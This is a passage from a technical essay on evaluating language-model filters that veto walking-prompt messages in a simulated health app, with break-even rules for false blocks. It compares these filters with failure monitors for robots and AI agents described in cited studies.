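With daily messages, habituation reaches its maximum on day 20, and messages on the remaining 30 days add no steps. With a message every other day, habituation never rises above 0.5, so each message still adds at least 100 steps. A filter that is wrong half the time therefore leads to 75% more added steps than a perfect one.

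A single wrong block involves the same trade-off. At a habituation of 0.5, the person takes 90 fewer steps today. The block also leaves habituation 0.1 lower than a message would have, which adds 20 steps to the effect of each later matching message, so five of those messages make up the loss. For someone with no habituation, the block loses 190 steps and adds only 10 per later matching message, so it takes 19 messages to make up the loss.

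In an earlier experiment, Karine and Marlin compared Thompson sampling with three methods that take later effects into account, using simulated people who can always walk. After training on 1,500 simulated trials, the forward-looking methods averaged about 3,000 extra steps per trial and Thompson sampling about 1,500. That gap is several times larger than the filter's gain in January, and reading descriptions played no part in it.

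Llama 3 8B wrongly blocked 23% of fine messages in the July reading test, while Llama 3 70B blocked none. Llama 3 8B therefore gave people more rest, which would explain its higher totals. But in the settings where people can almost always walk, that many wrong blocks should also have put it clearly ahead of no filter, and it was not. The table probably exaggerates the effect of wrong blocks, because the real policy receives the habituation level and proposes silence on some days. The longer prompt in the trials may also have caused fewer wrong blocks than the reading test's prompt. The published results include no error counts from the trials, so they can't settle this.

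The difference could also be due to chance. If the totals varied as much between trials as they did in January, the medians of two models with five trials each would have to be roughly 150 steps apart to be distinguishable from noise.

Even so, reward is a poor measure of how accurately the filter interprets descriptions. In May, Karine and Marlin got similar totals from three models whose accuracy ranged from 86% to 98%. In July, the fullest prompt had the best median reward in six of eight combinations with Llama 3 8B as the filter, and they concluded that removing parts of the prompt tends to hurt performance. But a prompt that made the model block more healthy people could also have raised the total. Finding the prompt that helps the model interpret descriptions most accurately would require counts of correct and incorrect allows and blocks for each version.

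These results don't make wrong blocks desirable, because if people need rest from messages, the policy can schedule it for suitable days. An evaluator who picks the filter with the highest reward may be choosing one that makes up for a flaw in the policy, and that filter would lose its advantage once someone fixed the flaw.

### How wrong messages end a trial

Accuracy predicts outcomes equally poorly, because the harm from a wrong message depends on when the other wrong messages arrive. With the harsh penalty, three wrong messages in a row raise the risk from zero to its limit and end the trial, and each remaining day counts as zero steps.

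Suitable messages between the wrong ones help the person recover, because each one on a walking day cuts the current risk by a tenth. If four suitable messages separate each wrong one from the next, the fifth wrong message ends the trial. With five in between, the risk levels off just below 0.98 and the trial continues. Mismatched messages also add risk, so the real margin is smaller.

The next table shows how many wrong messages to expect over 50 days if the policy proposes a message every day and nobody quits. The 0.6% is Llama 3 8B's wrong-allow rate in the July reading test.

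| Long-run share of cannot-walk days | No filter | Wrong-allow rate 0.6% | Wrong-allow rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 18.3 | 0.11 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 12.3 | 0.07 | 1.2 |
| 9.1% | 4.4 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| 5.3% | 2.6 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

With 12 or 18 wrong messages, quitting early is almost certain under the harsh penalty, which is consistent with the unfiltered trials in the 25% setting. Even a filter that misses one case in ten brings the average number of wrong messages below the three needed to end a trial.

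The average number of wrong messages doesn't show how often they occur on consecutive days. One misread cannot-walk description can produce a wrong allow every day until the person recovers. In the 37.5% setting, a quarter of spells last at least three days, and a trial contains about nine spells. If the filter misreads 10% of descriptions and repeats the mistake every day, about one trial in five will include three wrong messages in a row within a single spell. If it instead made an independent error on 10% of days, this would happen in fewer than one trial in 200, even though the wrong-allow rate and the expected number of wrong messages would be the same. An evaluator should therefore record the longest run of wrong allows in each trial as well as the total.

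The published medians can also hide early exits. In the 9.1% setting, roughly 40% of trials should contain a spell of three days or more, and an unfiltered policy that messages every day would lose all of those people under the harsh penalty. But the median may barely change if fewer than half of the trials go badly. With five trials, two could end early without affecting it much. The near-equal results for people who can almost always walk may therefore hide a real benefit for a minority. Reporting the share of trials that end early would show that benefit.

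### What the policy learns behind a filter

The filter also changes the policy's records, and so its later proposals. For each action $a$, Thompson sampling keeps an estimate $\mu_a$ of how the day's variables affect the steps, and a measure $\Sigma_a$ of how uncertain that estimate is. After an action, Karine and Marlin update only the entry for the action that the app really took. In the simplest case, where the policy has no variables and just estimates an average for each action, their equations reduce to

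$$\frac{1}{\Sigma_a'} = \frac{1}{\Sigma_a} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mu_a' = \Sigma_a'\left(\frac{r}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\mu_a}{\Sigma_a}\right)$$

where $r$ is the day's extra steps, $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the step count, and the dashes mark the updated values. Karine and Marlin set $\sigma^2$ to 625 and start every action at $\mu_a = 0$ and $\Sigma_a = 100$. After $n$ messages of one type that brought $\bar r$ extra steps on average, the estimate is

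$$\mu_a = \frac{n\,\bar r}{n + 6.25}$$

This example is derived from these equations, not from an experiment. Suppose the policy proposes the same message on 40 days in the 25% setting. The person can walk on 30 of those days, and the message adds 100 steps on each of the 30, if we ignore habituation. The estimate depends on the filter and on what the app records.

| | Entries for the message | Average steps per entry | Policy's estimate |
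|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 40 | 75 | 65 |
| Perfect filter | 30 | 100 | 83 |
| Filter with Llama 3 8B's error rates | 23 | 100 | 79 |
| The same filter, but the app records the proposed message | 40 | 58 | 50 |

A good filter makes the message look better by blocking it on days when it would have failed. The app records those as days with no message, which add no extra steps anyway, so the policy's estimate for silence stays near zero. The last row shows why the app must record whether it actually sent the message. Otherwise, blocked days lower the policy's estimate for the message, and wrong blocks make a useful message look poor.

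If researchers later removed the perfect filter, the message would add only 75 steps on average, but the policy's estimate would still be 83. After another 20 messages, the estimate would only fall to 80. In this simulator, the overestimate does little damage, because a policy trained without the filter would also send messages rather than send nothing. The main loss is that the app could send messages on cannot-walk days. The overestimate would matter more if the app had another option of similar value, such as a stretching suggestion that also suits people who can't walk.

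Researchers have measured the effect of removing a filter in robots and games, where such filters are often called shields. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that checks each action the learner selects and replaces it only if it is unsafe. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that simulated robots trained with a collision filter, using a standard learning method, collided in 98% of test episodes without it.

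Gadipudi and colleagues identify two causes. The filter changed unsafe actions into safe ones, but the learner credited the good outcomes to the unsafe actions. The filter also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contained hardly any. Recording the action the app actually took, as Karine and Marlin do, avoids the first problem but not the second. A messaging policy behind a good filter still gets little data on days when a message doesn't work or on people with a high disengagement risk.

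Gadipudi and colleagues trained new robot policies only on actions that had passed through the filter, and also had them imitate the filter in artificial near-collisions. With only each robot's local sensors and no filter, these policies had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes. This worked because a robot's sensors detect the obstacle. The messaging policy can't learn to imitate its filter this way because it receives neither the walking state nor the description, and the filter relies on both.

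Penalising blocked actions is a weaker remedy. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), programs learned to play a two-player version of the video game Snake, and a filter blocked moves that risked a collision. In games played without the filter, a program trained with it won 698 of 1,000, while a program trained without it won 870. Programs trained with the filter and penalised for blocked moves won at most 776. When the filter stayed on during play, all the programs won between 906 and 925 games.

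Gradually removing the filter worked better in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), which covers six simulated navigation tasks. After learning, agents that had never had a filter averaged 1,023 safety violations, agents that lost it suddenly averaged 502, and agents that lost it gradually averaged 5. Early protection helped because the tasks were hard to learn without it. But gradual removal works by letting the agent learn which situations are dangerous. The messaging policy can't distinguish days when the person cannot walk from other days, so phasing out the filter would lower its estimate for messages in general without teaching it when not to send one.

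Keeping the filter on avoids most of this. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety rules in mind, provided the filter never lets the system leave the safe region. *FAITH* (2026) has a similar result for a perfect filter but notes that a learned filter only approximates one, so the guarantee doesn't carry over. A language model that reads short descriptions is even further from perfect, and 50 days is too short to rely on results about eventual performance.

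Replacing the filter is a milder version of removing it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy adapts to that filter's corrections. If a study switched from Llama 3 8B to a newer model halfway through, the policy would still have estimates it formed while the old model was deciding what to block. The evaluator should therefore test the switch in the simulator, with the policy's records carried over, and not just test the new model from day one.

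### The comparisons a sound test needs

The published trials compare the filtered app with the same policy and no filter, and they vary the language model and the prompt. Because any block can raise the step count, beating the unfiltered app doesn't show that the filter understood the descriptions. A sound test runs at least four other versions alongside it, with the same policy in each:

- **No filter.** This shows the total effect of adding the filter, including the effect of rest.
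- **A filter that is given the hidden state.** It blocks every message on cannot-walk days and no others, so it shows what perfect reading would achieve. It won't necessarily have the highest reward, since a filter that also blocks healthy people may collect more steps.
- **Random blocking at the same rate.** This filter ignores the description but blocks as often as the language model does. With Llama 3 8B's error rates, that means 42% of messages in the 25% setting and 27% in the 5.3% setting. It should choose once per description and keep that verdict until a new one arrives, so that its blocks come in similar runs. Any lead the language model has over random blocking comes from reading the text.
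- **A keyword rule.** It blocks if the description contains words such as "hurts", "sick" or "injury", which the evaluator lists before seeing the test descriptions. If it does as well as the language model, the app doesn't need the language model for descriptions like these.

Karine and Marlin's three papers include only the first of these four. The trials with Llama 3 70B come close to the second because that model made almost no errors in the reading test. The smaller models' higher totals are therefore a sign that some of their gain came from rest rather than reading, and random blocking would test this directly.

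Another check would be to repeat the comparison with a policy that already accounts for habituation. Karine and colleagues point to the HeartSteps method, which adds an estimate of a message's later effects to the immediate reward. If Llama 3 8B still did better than Llama 3 70B with such a policy, rest would be a less likely explanation.

All versions should be tested on the same simulated people, with identical walking states, contexts and descriptions on each day. The evaluator can then compare the versions person by person, which removes much of the chance variation left by five separate trials. The evaluator can also branch the simulation at a single wrong block and measure how much that error lowered or raised the person's final step count.

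## Working out how many errors a filter can afford

Llama 3 8B blocks 23% of the messages that people could have acted on, and lets through fewer than 1% of those the app should withhold. Whether the filter improves the app also depends on how often people can't walk, and on how much good a right block does compared with the harm of a wrong one. A short calculation from these quantities gives the highest rate of wrong blocks at which a filter still does more good than harm.

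### A break-even rule for a veto

The calculation compares the app with and without the filter, so only blocked messages affect the result. Like the simulator, it assumes that people react to a wrongly allowed message as they would if the app had no filter.

Let $s$ be the share of proposed messages that reach someone who can't walk, $m$ the wrong-allow rate and $b$ the wrong-block rate. Let $L$ be the loss that a right block avoids, and $G$ the gain that a wrong block gives up. For each proposed message, the filter avoids an average loss of $s(1-m)L$ and gives up an average gain of $(1-s)\,b\,G$. These are equal when the wrong-block rate is

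$$b^* = \frac{s\,(1-m)\,L}{(1-s)\,G}$$

A filter is better than no filter if its wrong-block rate is below $b^*$ and worse if it is above. The table gives $b^*$ for the four walking settings, assuming the benefit of a right block equals the loss from a wrong one. The last two columns show how many times larger $L$ must be than $G$ for each of the two smaller models to break even.

| Share of cannot-walk days | Affordable wrong-block rate, equal stakes | $L/G$ needed by Llama 3 8B (blocks 23.2%) | $L/G$ needed by Gemma 2 9B (blocks 16%) |
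|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 33% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 9.1% | 9.9% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 5.3% | 5.5% | 4.2 | 2.9 |

With equal stakes, Llama 3 8B passes easily in the 25% setting and fails badly in the 5.3% setting. It breaks even when people in the population can't walk on about 19% of days. Llama 3 70B passes in every setting, even if its true wrong-block rate is 0.6%, the upper limit from the reading test.

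Equal stakes are only a convenient starting point, and doctors have a method for choosing something more realistic. Decision curve analysis, which medical researchers use to evaluate diagnostic tests, works out the ratio of harms from the risk at which a person would want to act. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He therefore considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four. If $p_t$ is this threshold and $n$ the number of patients, the test's net benefit is

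$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here, a message filter's correct blocks are true positives and its wrong blocks are false positives. Researchers who would withhold a message once the chance that the person can't walk reaches 20% are treating $L$ as four times $G$. In the 5.3% setting, this raises the maximum acceptable wrong-block rate to 22%, and Llama 3 8B still narrowly fails. With a 10% threshold, the limit is 50% and the filter passes.

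Study teams may well disagree about the threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, advise recommending a test if it has the highest benefit across a range of preferences. For Llama 3 8B in the 5.3% setting, the recommendation changes at a threshold of about 19%. Reporting this threshold is more useful to a study team than reporting a single pass or fail.

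The filter should also be better than blocking every message. Llama 3 8B meets this requirement in the 25% setting unless a wrong allow is more than 384 times as bad as a wrong block.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses average values for $L$ and $G$, although both change from day to day. Two filters with the same error rates can have different values of $L$ if one makes its errors in runs. When habituation is high, $G$ can be negative, and an evaluator who finds this should fix the policy's timing before using the rule.

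The evaluator also has to measure the base rate on days when the policy proposes a message. A policy that sends fewer messages after inactive days would already avoid some of the days when people can't walk, so the filter would have fewer to catch. The rule also leaves out the burden of using the filter, including the effort of writing a description each morning. If that effort is equivalent to losing a few steps per person per day, the evaluator should subtract those steps from the benefit before finding the break-even point.

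### Measuring the stakes by branching

Branching replaces the guesses for $L$ and $G$ with measurements. When the filter must decide, the evaluator saves everything that affects what happens next: the person's walking state, context, habituation and disengagement risk, the policy's estimates, and the position of the random number generator. The value of a block is the difference in total steps between the branch that blocks the message and the branch that sends it.

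We can work out a small example with the July equations by hand. Suppose five days remain after today, and on each of them the person can walk and gets a message that matches the context. Today's message also matches, and the harsh penalty applies.

| Today's situation | Total extra steps if sent | Total extra steps if blocked | Value of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't walk, disengagement risk 0.7, no habituation | 0 | 850 | +850 |
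| Can't walk, disengagement risk 0.2, no habituation | 800 | 850 | +50 |
| Can walk, no habituation | 990 | 850 | −140 |
| Can walk, habituation 0.5 | 390 | 400 | +10 |

In the first row, the message makes the person quit, so a correct block saves all five remaining days. In the second row, the person stays either way, and the block only spares them a little habituation. If $L$ and $G$ are taken from the second and third rows, the maximum acceptable wrong-block rate in the 25% setting falls from 33% to 12%, and Llama 3 8B fails in a setting where it passed with equal stakes. In the last row, $G$ is negative because blocking a healthy person gains ten steps.

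In a full trial the later days are random, so the evaluator runs each branch several times, using the same random draws for both choices. $L$ is the average value of a block over the saved days when the person couldn't walk. $G$ is the average over the other saved days, with its sign reversed. Both depend on what the policy and filter do afterwards, so they need recalculating if either the policy or the filter changes.

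### Robot monitors that cost more than they saved

*RESCUE* applies branching on a much larger scale, to monitors that raise an alarm when they predict that a robot arm will fail. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues tested two policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They saved the simulation every eight or ten steps and ran 128,340 branches from the saved states. In some branches the policy continued. In others the arm first performed a fixed recovery routine in which it froze, put down anything it seemed to be holding, and backed away.

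Before using the branches, the researchers checked that a restored simulation repeated the original run. The arm's motion matched in all 3,000 replays, but a stricter test showed that some restored robots were receiving the wrong camera input, so the researchers had to rerun those branches. The same check would be worthwhile in a messaging simulator, where failing to restore the current description, for example, would invalidate the comparison.

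The branches showed that the value of an alarm depends on what happens after it. For one policy on the harder set of tasks, 66 attempts failed, and only 14 had any saved moment from which carrying on would probably have worked. When the recovery routine was also available, the number rose to 34. But the routine wasn't always the better choice. For a version of the policy weakened by adding noise to its movements, 50 of 51 failures were recoverable by carrying on and only 43 by using the routine.

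The researchers then calculated how many false alarms a monitor could afford if each alarm stopped the robot and started a new attempt. Their formula is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{\Delta + C}$$

Here $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, $d$ is the share of those failures the monitor catches, and $c$ is the cost of one time step. A failing attempt would run until step $T_f$, but the alarm stops it at step $t_d$. The denominator is the full cost of a needless reset, where $\Delta$ is the time the reset takes minus the time the interrupted attempt would still have taken, and $C$ is the expected cost of starting again. Like the rule for message filters, this one combines the odds of failure, the catch rate, and the ratio of the saving from a correct alarm to the cost of a false one.

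In the worked case, 13.7% of attempts failed. The monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress, caught 87.9% of the failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Each catch therefore saved 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. Each false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, 14 times as much as a catch saved. The monitor would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Using it added the equivalent of 0.08 resets per completed task compared with leaving the robot alone. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would break even with false alarms on only about 3% of successful attempts.

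The researchers set the alarm threshold to give 5% false alarms on one set of attempts, but the rate rose to 7.25% on new ones. Another monitor with the same target reached 26.5%. An evaluator should therefore use the false alarm rate measured on fresh data in the break-even rule.

These limits are so low partly because failures did little harm. Every failed attempt ran out of time, and nothing broke. If a failing robot could drop something valuable, a correct alarm would prevent more harm, and the monitor could make more mistakes and still be useful. The result is strong evidence that a monitor can detect failures well without being useful, but 1% is not a general limit for filters.

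The usual ways of evaluating monitors didn't show whether using one was better than never intervening. The researchers applied five measures of detection and timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test condition, and 61 of the 75 results favoured the monitor. When they compared the losses from using each monitor with the losses from never intervening, the monitor did better in none of the 15 combinations. The 75 results overlap heavily, so they aren't 75 independent tests. Detection scores were good partly because failed attempts always lasted the full 220 steps, which meant that a score based only on an attempt's length separated failures from successes perfectly.

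Random alarms were a weak control. The monitor did better than random alarms at the same rate in five of the 15 combinations, but so did a deliberately reversed monitor, which treated good progress as a sign of trouble, in all four conditions where the researchers tried it. A message filter therefore needs to do better than random blocking, but that alone doesn't show that it is worth using. It also has to do better than no filter.

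Some monitors did help when failures were common. With the weakened policies, a monitor that used the policy's internal signals led to a lower loss, measured in resets per task, than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The largest reduction was 0.04 resets per task, when 34% of attempts failed. Sending alarms to the recovery routine instead of a full reset also cut the added loss by a factor of 3 to 13, although on the stronger policies no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. Thresholds chosen to minimise loss directly never raised an alarm on new data in five of eight configurations.

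### When the interruption causes the failure

Blocking a walking message does little harm beyond the lost steps, but interrupting an AI agent mid-task can make it fail when it was about to succeed. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this by running agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small language model that predicted failure. When the critic predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its instructions.

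Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, $r$ the share of those failures that it turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The critic then helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

This rule compares final outcomes, so it doesn't require labels for individual decisions or separate estimates of $L$ and $G$. An evaluator could apply it in the messaging simulator by counting the people who complete the trial only with the filter and those who complete it only without it.

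The critic predicted failures well, with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that it scored a random failure as riskier than a random success, and 0.5 is chance. However, on a set of questions that require combining several facts, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%. A second agent stayed at 70% with the same critic and intervention. A third agent succeeded on 57% of tasks when left alone, 49% with interventions at random moments, and 51% with the critic's interventions. Most of the harm therefore came from interrupting the agent at all, since the critic's timing recovered only 2 of the 8 percentage points lost.

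The critic did better on a set of simulated household tasks where agents usually failed. In a pilot with 50 tasks, the failure rate was 89%, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%. At those recovery and disruption rates, the critic would raise success only if the failure rate was above 82%, so the pilot correctly predicted a gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best of four versions raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

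Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment, but that may be too small to detect modest benefits. Their pilot's published rates are consistent with three passes through the 50 tasks in which the critic rescued 16 attempts and spoiled 9. If rescued and spoiled attempts were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. A pilot of this size can reveal a loss of 26 percentage points, which Vasudev and colleagues consider its main purpose, but it can't confirm a gain of three or four points.

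Far more false alarms are acceptable if the interrupted work isn't lost. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, used a small monitor to stop coding agents that seemed likely to fail. The agent then restarted and could reuse the code edits from the stopped attempt. One agent's success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, even with the threshold set for a target false-alarm rate of 25% among runs that would have succeeded.

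An extra attempt can raise the success rate even if the monitor is poor. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts. Wang and colleagues included a comparison in which the same alarms triggered a restart from scratch, and the success rate was only 66.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from saving the edits. By the same logic, an app that postponed a blocked message until the evening could tolerate more wrong blocks than one that dropped it.

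### Equal risk, opposite decisions

In the branching example, the value of blocking a message to someone who can't walk was 850 steps at a disengagement risk of 0.7 and 50 steps at 0.2. Suppose the filter estimates from an unclear description that there is a 20% chance the person can't walk. At the higher risk, blocking gains $0.2 \times 850 - 0.8 \times 140 = 58$ steps on average, while at the lower risk it loses 102. The filter should therefore block the message to the higher-risk person and send the one to the lower-risk person, even though its estimate is the same for both.

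*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with AI agents. The agents attempted household tasks in a text-based simulator, and an oversight system could let them continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. The researchers ran all three options from the same point in each task. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Where quitting was best, it was usually because the expert couldn't save the task either.

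They then trained two versions of the oversight system with the same 26 inputs, type of model and procedure for setting thresholds. One learned to predict whether the agent would fail, and the other learned how much a handover would be worth. They measured regret, the average gap between the results of the best option and the chosen one, on a scale where success is worth roughly 1 and quitting 0. Regret was 0.513 for the first version and 0.094 for the second.

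Recalibrating a confidence score so that its probabilities matched how often agents failed cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret at 0.318. Recalibration of this kind changes the scores without changing their order, so two cases that have the same score but need different actions still have the same score afterwards.

The advantage persisted in a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert. A system trained on the results of all the options handed over 35% of tasks to the expert and succeeded on 45% of tasks overall. A system that relied on predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate. But with a failed task scored as −1 and quitting as 0, the better system's average score was only 0.03 higher than quitting every task immediately. The agents were also small models from 2024, and the offline advantage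 was slight on two sets of reasoning questions.

If the stakes are the same for everyone, a simple message filter needs only the probability that the person can't walk, and the app should block the message when that probability is above $G/(L+G)$. When the stakes differ, the filter also needs the person's risk of quitting, or the app needs a separate threshold for people at high risk. In the simulator, the policy already receives this risk, so the app could choose the threshold after the language model has estimated the probability. A real study would need a substitute for this risk, such as how often the person has recently ignored messages.

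An evaluator could instead train the filter on branch results, as Zhang and colleagues did. They kept 92% of the gain by running only the quarter of the extra branches where the predictions were least certain. But a filter trained on total steps would also learn to make wrong blocks wherever $G$ is negative.

### Exact knowledge and small errors

In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested a robot-arm filter that in effect had access to the hidden state. Before the robot moved, the filter ran the proposed movement in an exact copy of the simulation. If the movement would break a safety rule, such as by pushing an object the robot should leave alone, the filter tried 15 other movements from the same policy. It chose the one with the fewest violations, and if all of them were unsafe, it also tried lifting the arm out of the way.

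On the two main families of tasks, the share of attempts without a safety violation rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points. In one case it rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 88% to 83%. Completion fell even with perfect foresight because some safe movements didn't accomplish the task.

Bolla then replaced the exact copy with learned critics that predicted whether a movement would be unsafe. The best ones recognised dangerous situations with an AUROC of 0.864, but so did a critic that never received the proposed movement and could judge only the situation. When the critics ranked 16 movements in the same situation, their scores were between 0.551 and 0.560, barely above chance. Few of their training examples contained both safe and unsafe movements, so better data might improve their rankings.

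The distinction matters less for a veto than for a filter that can choose a replacement. On a day when someone can't walk, all three messages are wrong, so a veto only has to recognise that kind of day and send nothing. If the designers let the filter swap a walking message for a stretching one, it would have to compare actions, and a good detection score would no longer be sufficient evidence. Bolla's results also suggest that a safe default provides much of the safety benefit. A filter that could only choose between the proposed movement and the default of lifting the arm came within 0.8 points of the full filter's safety rate on one set of tasks and 3.5 on another.

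Small errors in the filter's information removed much of its safety gain. When Bolla shifted the positions of objects in the copy by a median of 3.18 millimetres, the filter lost 70% of that gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another, though the second estimate is less certain. Part of the loss arose because the shifted copy sometimes showed an object as already out of place, so the filter couldn't detect a new violation.

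The median error was a poor predictor of how much of the safety gain was lost. A system that estimated positions from camera images had a median error of only 0.56 millimetres for objects the robot should leave alone. Using its estimates still preserved 6.5 points less of the safety gain than using artificial errors of about the same median size, because the system was occasionally far off and was less accurate on objects the robot was handling. A message filter could have a similar weakness. If it interprets most descriptions correctly but often misinterprets those from people who are close to quitting, its average accuracy will be high but most of the avoidable harm will remain.

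### A filter that had less to catch as the models improved

A medical example shows how the break-even point moves when the system being filtered improves. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had language models answer simulated patients' questions about preparing for a colonoscopy. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, checked each answer against the hospital's instructions. The filter replaced any answer that DeepSeek-R1 judged wrong with advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider.

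The filter cut the error rate of Mistral Large, the weakest model in this test, from 31.9% to 10.8%. For o3, the strongest, the rate fell only from 6.5% to 5.2%. Human raters had marked which errors could do harm, for instance by leading to a cancelled procedure. The filter removed 22 of Mistral Large's 33 harmful answers but only one of o3's ten.

These figures exclude the correct answers that the filter replaced. Kaumenova and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that needless referrals could make the filter counterproductive. Their separate test of DeepSeek-R1 as a judge allows a rough estimate. On 252 answers, it agreed with the experts 217 times, with a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.58 for wrong answers. Those results imply that it caught about 23 wrong answers, missed 17, and flagged 18 correct answers as wrong. At that rate, the filter would have replaced about 8.5% of the correct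 answers.

The next table applies this rate to all four models. The last column is an estimate, because the judge may flag correct answers more often for some models than for others.

| Model | Wrong answers before filtering | Wrong answers caught | Harmful answers caught | Correct answers replaced (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 80 of 251 | 53 | 22 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 of 237 | 23 | 12 | 16 |
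| GPT-4.1 | 23 of 250 | 8 | 1 | 19 |
| o3 | 15 of 231 | 3 | 1 | 18 |

If replacing a correct answer is as bad as missing a wrong one, the filter is clearly worth using for Mistral Large and probably for Llama 3.3 70B. For o3, it replaces about six correct answers for every wrong answer it catches, and about 18 for every harmful one. A hospital might accept that if it considered a needless phone call a minor problem and a cancelled procedure a serious one, but it would have to make that judgement explicitly.

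A better model leaves the judge fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to block by mistake, which is the same problem a message filter has in a healthy population. The judge also caught a smaller share of the better model's errors, 20% for o3 compared with 66% for Mistral Large, perhaps because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Both changes lower the highest wrong-block rate at which the judge still does more good than harm. If missing an error is as bad as blocking a correct answer, that limit was about 31% for Mistral Large and 1.4% for o3. A filter that was worth using with an older model could therefore do more harm than good with a newer, better one.

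## Reducing errors when the description is unclear

When someone writes "I am tired", the simplest way to find out whether they can walk is to ask them. Other remedies, such as a better prompt or a specially trained classifier, only improve the app's guess.

### Asking the person

If the app in the messaging simulator asked "Can you walk today?" every morning and people answered truthfully, their answers would reveal the hidden state and the app would no longer need a language model. An evaluator should include this version of the app in the test. If reading free text does no better than asking this yes-or-no question, the language model isn't worth using.

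Free text covers constraints nobody foresaw. A person might write that wildfire smoke has reached their street or that they have a newborn at home, and no checklist would include every such constraint. Text can also show how long a problem will last, as in "my cast comes off on Friday". Karine and Marlin suggest asking people each morning how they feel, or whether anything is stopping them from taking part. People could also send a description whenever something changes, by voice if that is easier.

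The wording of a yes-or-no question has to match the scoring rule. Someone who has no time might truthfully answer yes when asked if they can walk, but "I don't have time" is on the simulator's cannot-walk list. The question "Would a suggestion to go for a walk suit you today?" fits that list better. The app could ask this and leave space for an optional comment.

Answering questions also takes effort, and people skip some. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research* reviews studies that sent adolescents and young adults short surveys during daily life. Average response rates were 91% in studies with one diary entry a day and 77% in studies with several prompts a day. The true rates are probably lower, because 13 of the 48 studies reported dropping participants from their analysis. For adults, *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment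 of Self-Reported Health-Related Behaviors* puts the average at 81.9% across 68 data sets and finds inconsistent evidence on whether fewer prompts raise it.

Very short questions seem to bother people less. *Longitudinal User Engagement with Microinteraction Ecological Momentary Assessment (μEMA)* compares single questions with longer question sets among 179 people. People answered 80% of the single questions they received, which came about 59 times a day, and 71% of the question sets, which came about 14 times a day. Both rates fall to about 64% if we include prompts that never arrived, for instance because a device was off. One extra tap on an unclear morning is therefore a small request, but the app still needs a plan for when it gets no answer.

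### When a follow-up question is worth asking

A follow-up question is worth asking if the errors it prevents cost more than the trouble it causes. Let $q$ be the probability, given the description, that the person can't walk. As before, $L$ is the loss that a right block avoids and $G$ is the gain that a wrong block gives up. Without asking, the app loses $qL$ on average if it sends the message and $(1-q)G$ if it blocks it, so the better choice loses the smaller of the two. Suppose that a share $r$ of people reply, that a share $\varepsilon$ of replies are wrong, and that the question costs $c$ in burden. The app should then ask if

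$$r\,\big[\min\{qL,\,(1-q)G\} - \varepsilon\,(qL + (1-q)G)\big] > c$$

Suppose a description leaves a 20% chance that the person can't walk, 80% of people reply when the app asks, and 5% of replies are wrong. In the branching example, messaging someone with a high disengagement risk who couldn't walk lost 850 steps, and wrongly blocking a message lost 140. Without asking, the app should block, which loses $0.8 \times 140 = 112$ steps on average. Following the reply loses about 14, which is 98 fewer. Since 80% of people reply, asking saves up to $0.8 \times 98 \approx 78$ steps. For someone with a low disengagement risk, the loss $L$ from messaging them when they can't walk is only 50 steps, and asking the same question about the same description saves about 3.

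*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that remember users' preferences, proves a simpler version of this rule. If both errors are equally bad and everyone replies, an agent should ask when its chance of error exceeds the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the answers. The proof doesn't show how accurate people's answers are in practice. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a question has no positive information value if no answer would change what the agent believes, may do or should do. If a user has just reported a twisted ankle, asking whether they can walk is nearly such a question.

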